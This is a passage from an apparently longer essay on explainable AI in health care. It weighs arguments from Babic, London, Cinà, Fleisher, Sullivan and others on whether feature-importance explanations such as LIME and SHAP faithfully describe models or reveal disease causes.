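Babic, Gerke and colleagues doubt that most explanations achieve even that. Their 2021 article in *Science*, *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, is about methods that fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of a complicated one, as LIME does. The simple model can't match the original perfectly (if it did, it could replace the original), and the reasons drawn from it need not be the reasons for the original's output. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because users wrongly believe they understand the complicated model better. They add that a tiny change to the input, such as altering a few pixels, can produce a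 very different explanation.

This objection applies to explanations that copy the model poorly. For the diabetes formula, interventional SHAP values are exact, but a reader could still conclude from them that large breakfasts prevent diabetes. Babic and colleagues' objection concerns faithfulness to the model, while Carriero and colleagues' concerns the causes of disease. A method that fully resolved the first would not address the second.

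As an alternative, Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request the model's outputs for altered inputs. By Woodward's standard, this is itself a way of explaining the model.

They also make an exception for decisions about fairness. If a model's prediction of kidney damage determines who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use a readable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. The exception makes sense because the model's output is then a cause of what happens to the patient. The model's rule is a large part of why someone doesn't get a machine, but it has no part in why a patient has diabetes.

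### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Some philosophers think that medicine can do without explanations of AI. Alex John London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories about mechanisms have also often been wrong. London concludes that hospitals should judge AI mainly by how accurate and reliable it is at a specific task, since insisting on explanations could push them towards less accurate models.

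The usual reply is that doctors who prescribed drugs such as lithium didn't know the mechanism, but had evidence from trials that the drugs worked. An importance score based on correlations provides neither a mechanism for the disease nor evidence that an intervention would affect it, so the history of lithium is no reason to trust the score as an explanation.

London could accept that, because his argument is for using accurate models and doesn't depend on importance scores. The reply is a stronger objection if a model lacks evidence comparable to a drug trial. High accuracy on old records shows that the model's diagnoses are usually right, but not that patients do better when their doctors use it. Babic and colleagues, who also compare medical AI to approved drugs, noted in 2021 that most AI devices had entered the US market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent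 to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. They want regulators to emphasize trials more, at least for riskier devices, and explanations less.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the choice between trials and explanations. They agree that explanations can't replace trials and generally provide no evidence about causal effects. But they think comparing AI with drugs is misleading. They point to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the machines can fail in ways an operator needs to understand and control. AI can also fail in unusual ways, for example when the input data change or when a model relies on a non-causal association. They add that not knowing how a drug works is hardly desirable, even if doctors have to put up with it.

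The best argument for these explanations is that trials are slow and expensive, and many fail, so developers should use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before testing them on patients. This can work when an explanation reveals an obvious fault, as the readable rule about asthma did in the pneumonia model. But plausibility is an unreliable filter, as the reversed sign for age in the simulated hospital showed.

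Cinà and colleagues also argue that explanations work better for patient records than for images. A pixel means nothing by itself, whereas a clinician who sees that body mass index and glucose were important can judge whether the output is sensible. This is true, but knowing what a feature is doesn't tell a clinician why the model needs it. Breakfast, for example, has a clear meaning, but its negative score is still easy to misread.

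Defenders of these explanations respond to the objection that people misuse them by arguing that researchers also misuse p-values, and nobody takes that as a reason to give up significance testing. They recommend training users rather than abandoning explanations. Training could well stop doctors from reading importance scores as causes, but experiments so far give mixed evidence that explanations help doctors make decisions.

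### Useful simplifications

Explanations of complicated models omit some details and distort others, which critics treat as a defect. Will Fleisher argued in the journal *Episteme* in 2022 that this alone doesn't make them useless, because scientists routinely gain understanding from idealisations. A physicist may assume that the molecules of a gas are points that don't attract each other. This assumption is false, but it helps explain why the pressure rises when the gas is heated. Similarly, a simple formula that approximates a neural network's output for patients similar to a particular one can help someone understand the network by showing the pattern that matters most.

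According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Strevens holds that a false simplification (an idealisation) is harmless when what it gets wrong makes no difference to the outcome. By this standard, a summary that reports only total sleep is harmless if the model gives every hour of sleep the same weight, but not if it treats light and deep sleep differently.

In the 2024 paper *SIDEs*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan agrees that falsehood in itself isn't the problem, but argues that developers need to check whether each distortion is a successful idealisation or a deceptive one. She judges that leading feature importance methods don't yet pass this test.

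Schuster and Boge propose two checks. A single method should give consistent explanations in distinct but related cases, and different methods should agree in comparable contexts. They warn that agreement between methods isn't enough, because all of them can be wrong together. All five Shapley methods gave sleep a positive share, which is wrong if read as a claim about the disease.

Fleisher's defence is therefore reasonable for explanations of the model, where anyone can test a simplification by rerunning the program. But the idealised gas simplifies a real gas, while an importance score simplifies a program, so the defence doesn't extend to explanations of the disease.

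### The link between the model and the disease

In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2022), Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. One of her examples is a neural network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. She contrasts it with a model that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, where there is much less evidence about what could connect the two.

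Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in the journal *Erkenntnis* that not understanding a neural network does limit what people can understand with it. Both sides are partly right, because a dermatologist who wants to learn about skin cancer from the network needs to know both which properties of a mole it responds to and whether those properties are connected with the cancer. A faithful explanation of the model can help identify the properties, but research on patients is needed to establish their connection with cancer.

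Not every link is causal. The colour and shape of a mole are reliable signs of melanoma, though they don't cause it. Good evidence for that link justifies a diagnosis, but it doesn't tell a patient why the cancer developed.

The link between sleep and diabetes is much better studied in real people than the invented population might suggest. In several experiments, researchers cut healthy volunteers' sleep for a number of nights and found that their bodies responded less well to insulin, so short sleep may contribute to diabetes in real patients. If a clinic's model gives weight to sleep and a patient asks whether sleeping more would help, a doctor could reasonably mention those experiments, but the size of the model's score for sleep would add nothing to the answer.
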